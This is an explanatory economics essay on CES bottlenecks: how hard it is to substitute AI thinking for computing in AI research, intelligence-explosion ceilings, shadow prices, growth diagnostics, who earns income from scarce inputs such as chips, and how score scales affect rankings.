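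With total computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, σ, is 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing. The estimate falls to −0.10 when the input is instead the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, calculated as research computing divided by training computing. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

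Both estimates reflect the growing share of research budgets that firms spent on computing. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a firm uses 300 times as much of it per researcher. This is a strong response to the lower price, with σ at about 2.5. Now suppose we count experiments at the scale of the firm's largest training run, which has grown 600-fold. Each experiment costs 60 times as much relative to wages, yet the firm still runs half as many per researcher, so σ is only about 0.17. In both calculations, spending on computing per researcher has risen 30-fold relative to wages.

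Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. They consider the data for total computing power better, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if total computing power were the right input.

The estimate for frontier experiments has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each firm's research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same in every firm and year, so the data cannot show how firms changed it. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but this is not evidence that the model is right, because training computing appears on both sides.

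The one-third figure may be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the fraction stayed constant, the error would change only the constant in the regression and not the estimates of σ, but both estimates could be wrong if the fraction changed over time.

Whitfill and Wu report that other versions of the analysis give qualitatively similar results. For total computing power, most of these estimates lie between 1.5 and 2.8, but calculating computing prices differently gives 0.89. Because 0.89 is below one, it rules out an explosion in the model unless φ is above one, but it would still allow research to go about 30 times as fast if computing's share is two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

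### Why the bottleneck may be weaker than in factories

Tom Davidson, who wrote the note for Forethought, thinks estimates from other industries exaggerate the problem. He expects σ in AI research to be between about 0.83 and 1.

Some of Davidson's reasons concern the estimates themselves. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion could change the ratio of thinking to computing many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if everyone were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Elasticities also rise as people find new ways to work, and he expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research in days or weeks, where people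 might need years.

Davidson also argues that computing power is not really the scarce input. Researchers need experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many at a given level of capability. In the formula, this raises K and therefore the ceiling, but doesn't change σ. Greater efficiency doesn't help if research requires experiments near the size of the largest training runs, because those runs grow too. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

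AI researchers may also have several ways around the bottleneck. They could learn from smaller experiments, design better ones or stop unpromising ones early. Only one of these has to work, so Davidson thinks progress may depend on the strongest option instead of the weakest link.

Davidson's argument from the ceiling is less convincing. He finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of 10, and concludes that σ must be high. But the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is. His conclusion also depends on the computing share. A ceiling of 10 requires a σ of 0.77 if the share is one half, but 0.85 if it is two thirds. With the larger share, the lowest σ in Davidson's range gives a ceiling below 10, which he considers implausible.

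Davidson writes that the exact value of σ within his range makes little difference until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula gives a noticeable difference earlier. With equal shares and a thousand times as much thinking, research goes 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

He puts the chance of an explosion despite computing bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as better software alone achieving as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training.

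### Does a low σ fit the past?

A formula that describes today's laboratories should also make sense for earlier ones. Suppose that a laboratory's computing power has grown a million-fold since its early days and its cognitive labor a thousandfold. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.71, close to an estimate for American manufacturing that critics of the intelligence explosion have used. If computing's share is two thirds today, the formula implies that it was 97% at the start. Doubling the number of researchers would then have sped up the early work by only 2%, which is hard to believe.

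If we instead assume that the two inputs had equal shares in the early days, computing's share today would be only 6%. That is equally strange, because the laboratory would have little reason to buy more chips, yet AI companies spend enormous sums on them. With σ below one, an input should take up less of the budget as it becomes cheap and plentiful. Computing's share grew instead, which is why Whitfill and Wu's estimate for total computing power is so high.

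The objection is much weaker if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments. Their number has not grown a million-fold, so a low σ does not imply such extreme shares in the past. The dispute is then about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The elasticity σ may also have changed, since it need not be constant over such a wide range.

### When fewer tasks need people

So far AI could do all the thinking. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that some research tasks always need people, but that their share shrinks as AI improves. Call this share h. If AI labour is unlimited and people concentrate on the tasks that still need them, research can go at most

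h^(−1/(1−σ))

times as fast as people could manage alone. Here σ is the elasticity between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The ceiling is 6 times when people must do half the tasks, 370 times when they must do a tenth, and about 130,000 times when they must do one in a hundred. An explosion is therefore possible even if AI never takes over every task.

In this model, it requires each doubling of cumulative research to at least double both the AI labour that a given stock of chips can supply and the ceiling. Fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold research back, and if AI learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

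Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research yields 1.07 doublings of AI labour, which is barely enough. This estimate of the efficiency return is based on how quickly the amount of computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls.

Tadepalli estimates the return for the ceiling using a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The lengths of 96 test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. On that estimate, each doubling of research yields 3.45 doublings of the ceiling.

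These inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli draws them at random from plausible ranges and finds that an explosion occurs in 49% of cases, but warns that this figure is not a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning σ would remove only 2%.

But this is a different σ from the one Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power used to run AI researchers but not that used for experiments. If experiments are a gross complement to thinking, the earlier ceiling α^(−1/ρ) still applies, no matter how few tasks need people.

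### What the laboratories report

AI now writes most of Google's new code, with no obvious change in the pace of research. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

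This fits a computing bottleneck, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people still do most of the research.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal while the pace of progress stays the same if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu's remark does not include an estimate of how fast progress would have been without that help.

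Anthropic reports a faster change. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each.

If research needed all tasks in fixed proportions, having AI do 26% of the work instantly and moving people to the rest would make research only 1.35 times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, the limit is 2.2 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend toward AI that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

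Running AI to help with research also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI's help valuable.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate without more computing power or people only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to rise.

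Whitfill and Cunningham work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), they describe several possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In November, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In Tadepalli's model, this faster doubling raises the return for the ceiling from 3.45 to about 4.1 but leaves the efficiency return at 1.07. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power.

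### How laboratories could measure σ

None of these reports measures how much faster research would go with more thinking but the same computing power. Laboratories could find out by randomly giving some teams more computing power or more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it would be cheaper to use AI labour in place of extra researchers, or to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

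The managers' answers would probably be too imprecise. The table shows how much extra thinking would speed up research if computing's share is one half.

| σ | Twice the thinking | Ten times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Few managers could tell a 33% gain from a 47% gain, even though research can never exceed twice today's pace at the lowest σ in the table and has no limit at the other two. A trial would distinguish the three values much more clearly if it gave some teams ten times as much AI labour but the same computing power for experiments.

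## What is it worth to relieve a bottleneck, and who is paid for it?

A laboratory that knows it is short of computing power still needs to know how much extra research another chip would bring before it can decide how many to buy. Who controls the chips also matters, because a seller may be able to charge for much of the improvement.

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would improve the result, and its shadow price is the gain from relaxing it by one unit. In a CES function with a finite ρ, every dimension binds a little. People who say "the binding constraint" usually mean the one with the highest shadow price.

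Suppose again that perfect forecasts would save the manufacturer $10 million a year and that capture depends only on b. Its scores are 0.9 for software, 0.9 for skill and 0.3 for data. At ρ = 5, raising the data score by 0.01 is worth about $123,000 a year, while raising the software score by 0.01 is worth about $170. If cleaning up the records costs $200,000 a year for each 0.01, the firm should not do it, even though data are by far its worst bottleneck.

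### Dividing a budget

Suppose a firm is building its capabilities from nothing, each point on dimension d costs c_d, and the total budget is B. It wants the highest b it can get with Σ c_d e_d = B. At the best division, the last dollar adds the same amount to b on every dimension. Using the slope from earlier,

α_d (b/e_d)^(1+ρ) / c_d = λ

where λ (lambda) is the shadow price of the budget, the rise in b from one more dollar. Solving for the score gives e_d = b (α_d/(λ c_d))^(1/(1+ρ)). Since 1/(1+ρ) is σ,

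e_d is proportional to (α_d/c_d)^σ

The table applies this rule to two equally weighted dimensions, one of which costs 64 times as much per point as the other.

| σ | ρ | Expensive score as a fraction of the cheap one | Share of budget on the expensive dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinity | 1 | 98% |
| 1/6 | 5 | 1/2 | 97% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 89% |
| 1 | 0 | 1/64 | 50% |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/4,096 | 1.5% |

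At σ = 1/6, the firm spends nearly all its money to keep the expensive capability at half the level of the cheap one. At σ = 2, it buys almost none of the expensive capability.

The best share of the budget for each dimension equals its bottleneck share. Doubling the budget doubles every score and therefore b, so λ = b/B. Substituting this into the condition above gives c_d e_d/B = s_d.

A well-run firm will therefore have uneven scores whenever its capabilities differ in cost. But if ρ is 5, the manufacturer's scores make sense only if a point of data quality costs 729 times as much as a point of software. Under the harmonic mean, it would need to cost only nine times as much. When competent managers accept very uneven scores, either the weak capability is extremely expensive or substitution is easier than ρ = 5 implies.

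### When to leave the weakest dimension alone

Most firms already have some capabilities and cannot sell spare software quality to pay for better records. They do best to spend first wherever a dollar raises b most. With equal weights, that is the weaker of two dimensions unless it costs more per point by a factor of at least

(stronger score / weaker score)^(1+ρ)

For scores of 0.5 and 0.4, this factor is 3.8 at ρ = 5 and only 1.6 under the harmonic mean. A modest difference in cost can therefore reverse the order, as in the example of Zions's workforce.

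Sometimes money can't improve the weakest dimension. For example, the law may forbid a hospital from using patient records. The shadow price is then high but useless as a guide to spending. Improving the other dimensions hardly helps either, so the firm should look for a method that needs less of the missing input, or spend the money on another use of AI.

The second-weakest capability may also be only slightly stronger than the weakest. Suppose the manufacturer's planners score 0.35 instead of 0.9, so that skill is almost as weak as data. At ρ = 5, extrapolating from the shadow price of data gives a gain of $4.7 million a year for raising data quality from 0.3 to 0.9. The true gain is only $0.9 million, because skill becomes the bottleneck almost at once. The firm would therefore lose money if the data repair cost $2 million a year. If training the planners to 0.9 cost another $2 million,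 doing both would bring in $5.5 million for $4 million.

### How economists look for a binding constraint

Governments of poor countries face the same problem, because they have many possible reforms and limited political support to carry them out. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that they start with the reform that has the largest direct effect on growth.

Their argument begins with distortions, such as taxes or missing property rights, that make an activity worth more to society than to the person who does it, or the reverse. The benefit of slightly reducing distortion j is

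λ_j + effects on all the other distorted activities

where λ_j is the shadow price of that distortion. The second term can be negative. For example, a country may have tariffs on both steel and cars, so that it already makes more cars than it should. Cutting the steel tariff makes steel cheaper, but it also makes car production more profitable and so worsens the other distortion. If that distortion is severe enough, the country ends up poorer.

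Economists can rarely predict these side effects. Hausmann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing reforms with a large λ_j, since side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain. They warn against simply targeting the largest distortion. For example, abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do little if firms see nothing worth investing in. Similarly, the capability with the lowest score need not have the highest shadow price.

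The search follows a decision tree. An analyst first asks whether investment is low because projects earn little, because investors cannot keep what the projects earn, or because finance costs too much. If projects earn little, the analyst then asks whether the country lacks skills, roads or technology. If investors cannot keep the earnings, the cause may be high taxes, corruption or an unstable currency.

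Brazil and El Salvador show why an analyst needs prices as well as quantities. Both countries saved little, had little schooling and grew slowly around 2000, despite major reforms. Savings were clearly scarce in Brazil, where in 1998 foreign debt was 460% of yearly exports and overnight interest rates after inflation were above 30%. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and banks had so much spare money that they lent to firms in neighbouring countries. When emigrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise.

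Schooling followed the same pattern, with educated workers earning an unusually large premium in Brazil but a below-average one in El Salvador. More saving and schooling would probably have helped Brazil, while El Salvador first needed better investment opportunities. An index that scored the two countries on savings and education would have led to the same advice for both.

Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists four signs of a binding constraint, taken from later work by Hausmann and two co-authors. They carry over easily to the manufacturer's data:

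- The shadow price is high: managers would pay a lot for clean records.
- Changes in the constraint change the outcome: forecasts improved at the one warehouse that tidied its records.
- People try to get around it: planners keep private spreadsheets.
- Those who need it least do best: forecasts are good for new products, which have no old records to reconcile.

None of these signs requires an estimate of σ, but each can mislead. Planners may keep spreadsheets out of habit, and the warehouse with tidy records may also have the best manager.

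### What if several constraints bind at once?

According to Lippolis, Francisco Rodríguez asked in 2005 why a government should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two. In practice, the inventors of growth diagnostics themselves often recommend working on several constraints.

The CES function supports Rodríguez when two dimensions are about equally weak. In the earlier example with skill and data both at 0.3, suppose the firm can add 0.3 points in total. At ρ = 5, putting all the points into data raises b by 0.05, while splitting them equally between data and skill raises it by 0.16. Concentrating on one dimension makes sense if its score is far below the rest, or if splitting the effort would mean paying a large fixed cost twice.

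Lippolis also cites a harder problem, raised by Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf. The method cannot deal with a factor for which both supply and demand are low. A country may have few engineers and no firms that would employ them. Engineers' pay is then low, so the price test suggests that engineers are not a constraint, and a similar test of investment opportunities could miss the lack of engineers. This problem is most likely where inputs are hard to substitute, because more of one is then worth little without the other.

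Jesus Felipe and Norio Usui objected that the method assumes more investment is the key to growth, when growth often picks up without it. Avinash Dixit wanted researchers to establish how often each cause produces each symptom, as medical researchers do, instead of relying on a decision tree. Hausmann and his co-authors conceded that this would be better in theory but kept the tree because it is easier to understand.

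Mercer-Blackman's more practical complaint, in *Constraints to growth*, is that development banks that adopted the method seldom end up with clear priorities, because analysts can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. The method works best when shadow prices differ as sharply as they did between Brazil and El Salvador, but when they are close together, getting the order slightly wrong does less harm.

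### From the bottleneck share to income

In a competitive market, buyers pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output. Input d's share of income then equals its bottleneck share, as Jones and Tonetti assume when they use income shares to measure how much capital and labour contribute. Owners of a scarce input therefore receive a large share of income when substitution is hard, and lose much of that share when the input becomes plentiful.

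The table shows an economy that combines chips with everything else, using equal weights and σ = 1/2. The supply of everything else stays at 1.

| Supply of chips | Output | Chips' share | Income of chip owners | Income of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 0.32 | 1.28 |

When the supply of chips doubles from 1 to 2, output rises by a third but chip owners earn 11% less. Relieving a bottleneck can therefore greatly benefit others while lowering the income of those who own the scarce input.

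In general, the owners' income is s_d b, or α_d b^(1+ρ) e_d^(−ρ). If they supply 1% more, their income changes by

(1+ρ)s_d − ρ percent

which is positive only if s_d is above 1 − σ. At σ = 1/6, a single owner of the whole supply would lose income by expanding unless the input already took more than 83% of all income. Such an owner has a strong reason to keep the input scarce, even if producing more would cost nothing. Competing owners have no such reason, because each of them is too small to affect the price and gains by selling more.

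### What does the owner need to keep the income?

Suppose a consultant could repair the manufacturer's records and raise data quality from 0.3 to 0.9. With software and skill both at 0.9, this is worth about $5.3 million a year to the firm. The work costs the consultant $1 million a year.

If only one consultant can do the job, the fee could be anything between $1 million and $5.3 million. It will be near the top if the consultant has plenty of other clients and the firm urgently needs forecasts, and near the bottom if the firm can wait. If two consultants are equally good and both have time to spare, each will undercut the other until the fee is close to $1 million. The repair is worth as much as before, but the firm keeps nearly all the gain.

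Competition does not keep fees down if both consultants are fully booked. Clients then bid up fees until some drop out, and fees stay high only until more people learn the trade. An owner who wants a lasting income from a bottleneck therefore needs control that rivals can't easily copy, new supply that arrives slowly, and bargaining power with customers.

The economist David Teece applied similar reasoning to inventions in 1986. He argued that if competitors can easily copy an invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as specialised factories or a service network. A standard example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and lost the market within a decade. Teece blamed the loss on EMI's lack of the training and servicing that hospitals needed. Garicano and Saa-Requejo instead blame EMI's spending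 all its revenue on staying ahead of its rivals. Both accounts could be true, but only Teece's implies that EMI could have saved itself by buying or building a service network.

In 2006, Michael Jacobides, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Mie Augier argued that firms can help create bottlenecks, and profit from them, by shaping how an industry divides its work. The ideal position is a stage with few competitors, next to stages where many firms compete. A company may therefore give away designs or set open standards for its partners' products, because when those products are cheaper, more money is left for the stage it controls.

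### Chips, models and applications

In 2026 the clearest bottleneck in the AI industry was the supply of advanced chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a March analysis of the most heavily used advanced production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others. AI chips took 9% of that process's output in 2025, and the analysts expected the share to reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Memory chips come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts with these suppliers that newcomers cannot quickly match.

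These firms have most of what an owner needs to charge high prices: few rivals, slow new supply and customers without alternatives. Yet TSMC and Nvidia charge less than their customers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo write that the shadow price of computing power is far above the contract price, and suggest that the suppliers hold prices down so that the market grows. If so, some of the income from scarcity goes to customers with good contracts. For example, a cloud company that pays $4 for computing power worth $10 gains $6, even if it owns no chip factory.

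Model developers are in a weaker position. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that selling access to models is a "commodity trap". At least three companies offer models of similar quality, their costs are similar, and customers can switch between them almost at once. Competition should therefore push the price of a model's output down to the cost of running the model, however valuable the output is to customers.

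Some historical evidence supports this view. Narayanan and Kapur looked at six industries that needed huge investments, including railways, electricity and air travel, and found that the builders seldom kept much of the value they created. Telecom companies expanded capacity so far in the late 1990s that prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion. The exceptions were cloud computing, where customers find it hard to leave, and chip manufacturing, where TSMC has almost no rivals in the most advanced chips. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the low profits of the railway, electricity and telecom companies. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence about AI, which governments do not regulate in the same way.

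The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the spring, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, a widely used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Many customers paid about 22 times as much for the better model, so cheap models did not limit prices very tightly. But Anthropic told investors that it expected an operating profit of only about $559 million on second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, or 5%, and a return to losses later in the year. A fast-growing company that spends heavily on its next model can have a low margin even with considerable power over prices.

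Narayanan and Kapur calculate that AI companies with a 5% net margin would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment within five years. This overstates the difficulty, because accountants already deduct data-centre depreciation when calculating net profit.

Both pairs of writers expect much of the profit to end up closer to the customer, but they disagree about who will earn it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect it to go to firms that know how to reorganise work around AI. Those firms keep their own data, including the data they use to adapt a model, and can switch suppliers. Narayanan and Kapur think model developers can move into this business. An AI agent that works with every team in a company gradually learns how the company operates and becomes very hard to replace, unless the customer can transfer that knowledge to a competitor's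 agent. Developers would then own a scarce input they do not own today. They would also have to compete with companies such as Microsoft, which already have close ties to business customers.

The two accounts disagree about ownership, which σ does not determine. Even if reorganising work were the bottleneck in every firm, with the same share of output in both accounts, who receives the income would still depend on whether customers who switch suppliers can take with them what their AI agents have learned.

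### Why has employees' share of income fallen?

If AI makes machines abundant and human labour is hard to replace, labour should receive a growing share of income. In the table above, doubling the supply of chips raised the share of everything else from 50% to 67%. But in the United States, employees' share has fallen. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Employees are on course to receive less than half for the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929.

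The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which also fell to a record low. Profits grew by $400.9 billion in the same quarter, after growing by $74.4 billion in the first, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

The fall does not prove that σ is above one, because the simple prediction leaves out automation, which moves tasks, and the income from them, from people to machines. The prediction also assumes competition. If wages make up 55% of a firm's costs and the firm charges 10% more than its costs, employees receive only 50% of its income. Labour's share also falls if employers have enough bargaining power to pay workers less than they add to output. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, writes that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly over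 the past five years or so.

Garga and Olivei (2026), in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, compared industries to try to separate the effects of technology and market power on the labor share. They found that technology explains part of the fall in the labor share since the pandemic, and found less evidence that firms had gained market power for other reasons. New technology may also have given some firms more market power, so the two causes are hard to separate.

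AI is unlikely to have started the decline in labour's share of income. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) shows that the share stayed near 63% for much of the post-war period and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. The latest drop took it 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, with timing similar to that in earlier recoveries from recession. Shifts toward industries that employ few people explain almost none of the fall, which happened within industries. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks recent productivity gains also came before AI had much effect.

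Part of the fall in labour's share may come from how income is counted. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites research that attributes about a third of the fall to business owners, such as doctors and consultants, whose pay now counts as business income. ITIF's *The false panic over workers declining share of income* points out that domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would earn if they let their homes. From early 2015 to early 2026, rental income rose by 92% and wages and salaries by 68%. A CES function of machines and labour does not include this imputed rent, so 49.6% is not a clean measure of labour's bottleneck share.

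Employees' combined pay can rise even when their share of total income falls. For example, if total income grows by 10% while their share falls from 52% to 50%, their pay rises by almost 6%.

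## How should the scores, the weights and the elasticity be chosen?

Anyone can check income shares, which are in dollars, against the accounts, but a data quality score of 0.3 is a unitless number that an analyst chose. Another analyst could reasonably use a different scale, on which the same elasticity may rank the same firms differently.

### Measured quantities and rubric scores

The CES function works with ratios of its inputs. Measured quantities have a unit and a natural zero, so a factory that burns 200 tonnes of coal burns twice as much as one that burns 100. Rubric scores come from a list of descriptions, and their ratios can differ from the ratios of the quantities described. On Barr's workforce scale, a 9 is nine times a 1, but the share of employees using AI that earns a 9 (over 70%) is more than 14 times the share that earns a 1 (under 5%). The result can therefore depend on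 whether the scores or the shares go into the function.

Test results depend on how hard someone made the test, even though they look more like measurements. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 the same improvement in both.

### An elasticity means nothing without a scale

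Suppose an analyst replaces every score e_d by e_d^k, with k above zero, and keeps ρ the same. The new result is

(Σ α_d (e_d^k)^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ) = [(Σ α_d e_d^(−kρ))^(−1/(kρ))]^k

The expression in square brackets is the CES aggregate of the old scores with kρ in place of ρ. Raising it to the power k does not change the order of the firms, so the new scores with ρ give the same ranking as the old scores with kρ. The elasticity on the old scale is therefore 1/(1+kρ) instead of 1/(1+ρ).

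For example, the manufacturer scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another firm scores 0.5 on all three dimensions. Under the harmonic mean (ρ = 1), the manufacturer is ahead, by 0.54 to 0.50. If we square all the scores first, it falls behind, by 0.22 to 0.25. The harmonic mean of the squared scores ranks firms as ρ = 2 would on the original scores, but an analyst would report an elasticity of one half whether they used the original or the squared scores.

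A power of this kind cannot turn gross complements into gross substitutes, because kρ has the same sign as ρ, but other changes of scale can. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rate the mental demands of test questions on levels from 0 to 5. They assume each level is about 2.7 times as demanding as the one below and estimate an AI system's abilities on the resulting scale. The factor of 2.7 is a convention, since one system's test results cannot determine it.

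Suppose a system reaches levels 4, 4 and 2 on three equally important abilities. The harmonic mean of the converted scores corresponds to level 2.86. If each level were 7.4 times as demanding as the last, the harmonic mean would correspond to level 2.53. The geometric mean, which Prunty and colleagues use to match systems to jobs, corresponds to level 3.33 in both cases because it amounts to a plain average of the levels. It therefore has an elasticity of one on the converted scores and an infinite elasticity on the levels.

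The table shows how common changes of scale affect a ranking.

| Change to the scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | CES with ρ above 0 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all of them by the same number | same ranking | same ranking | same ranking | same ranking |
| Multiply one dimension only | changes its weight | same ranking | changes its weight | may change |
| Raise all of them to the power k | may change | same ranking | ρ becomes kρ | same ranking |
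| Add the same number to all of them | same ranking | may change | may change | same ranking |

### Where is zero?

Moving the zero point can also reverse a ranking. If the analyst decides that a score of 0.2 is worthless and subtracts 0.2 from every score, the manufacturer's scores become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. Its harmonic mean is then 0.23, below the even firm's 0.30. Adding a constant instead makes the scores more alike in proportion, and as the constant grows, every CES function comes to rank firms like a plain average. The Italian well-being index described earlier is an example.

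Many tests have no obvious zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, pure guessing gives 25%. A system that gets 40% could be scored as 0.40, its share of full marks, or as 0.20, its share of the distance from guessing to full marks. At ρ = 5, halving a score like this can almost halve the overall result if that score is already the bottleneck.

### Errors in the lowest score

Even if errors in a score average out to zero, they lower the average CES result whenever ρ is above −1. An underestimate of a score takes more off b than an equally large overestimate adds. If the error in dimension d has variance v, the average effect is approximately

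−½ (1+ρ) s_d (1 − s_d) b v/e_d²

where s_d is the bottleneck share. Suppose the manufacturer's true data quality is 0.3, but analysts report 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The harmonic mean then averages 0.525 instead of 0.54. At ρ = 5 the average hardly changes, because b is almost proportional to the data score, but a single assessment gives either 0.25 or 0.49.

The bias is largest for firms with no real bottleneck. If a firm's true score is 0.6 on all three dimensions, and each reported score is independently and equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low, the plain average of the reported scores will still be 0.6 on average. The CES result at ρ = 5 will average 0.57, and the minimum will average 0.525. With ten dimensions, the minimum would average 0.50, because at least one score is almost certain to be too low.

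An analyst who then recommends fixing the lowest-scoring dimension is targeting something that was never weak. Its score will probably rise at the next assessment even without the repair, and people will credit the repair. One remedy is to have two teams score the firm independently, then use the first team's scores to find the weakest dimension and the second team's scores to measure it.

Some dimensions are too unclear to score. Prunty and colleagues had two AI models rate about 19,500 test questions for 18 abilities. Their ratings were almost unrelated for two abilities, including remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped those abilities. To show how the remaining uncertainty affects the overall score, they calculated it for many plausible sets of abilities and reported the range.

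### What the weights mean

Weights depend on the scale too. If an analyst makes the standard for perfect data twice as demanding, every firm's data score halves. At ρ = 5, this has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the weight of data by 32.

Barr, following guidance from the OECD, treats weights as trade-offs between dimensions, not measures of importance. But importance is easier to ask about. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to choose the five abilities most essential to each of their main activities and divide 100 points among the five. The points show how important employees think each ability is, but not how much language ability would have to improve to make up for a worse memory.

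Questions about trade-offs can reveal both the weights and ρ. As shown earlier, one point of data is worth (α_i/α_j)(e_i/e_j)^(−(1+ρ)) points of software, where i is data and j is software. An analyst could first ask a manager how many points of software one point of data is worth to a firm that scores 0.6 on both. The scores cancel, so the answer is the ratio of the weights. The analyst then asks the same question about a firm that scores 0.3 on data and 0.9 on software. If the manager's answers are 1 and 9, then 3^(1+ρ) = 9 and ρ = 1. If the first answer is still 1, a second answer of 3 would mean ρ = 0, and 729 would mean ρ = 5.

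This method measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Prunty and colleagues choose the elasticity in their model of test results differently. They simulate systems with known abilities and look for the elasticity that best recovers those abilities. This can show that the statistical method works, but not how abilities combine in real work.

### How do children's skills combine?

Economists have run into the scale problem with real data. James Heckman and others use the CES function to study how a child's present skills combine with parents' investments, such as time and books, to produce later skills. In the best-known estimates, published in 2010, Flavio Cunha, Heckman and Susanne Schennach concluded that, for cognitive skills, substitution becomes harder as children grow older, which makes it harder to make up for a poor start. Governments could use such a result to decide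 whether to spend on toddlers or teenagers.

Nobody observes skill directly, so these studies rely on test scores, which they assume follow

test score = μ + λ log(skill) + error

Researchers usually set λ to 1 for one test, because skill has no natural unit. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, shows that this choice matters. Suppose the test reports a child's level in years and someone converts it to months, making every score 12 times as large. If λ is still 1, log(skill) also becomes 12 times as large, so the researcher has raised skill to the twelfth power.

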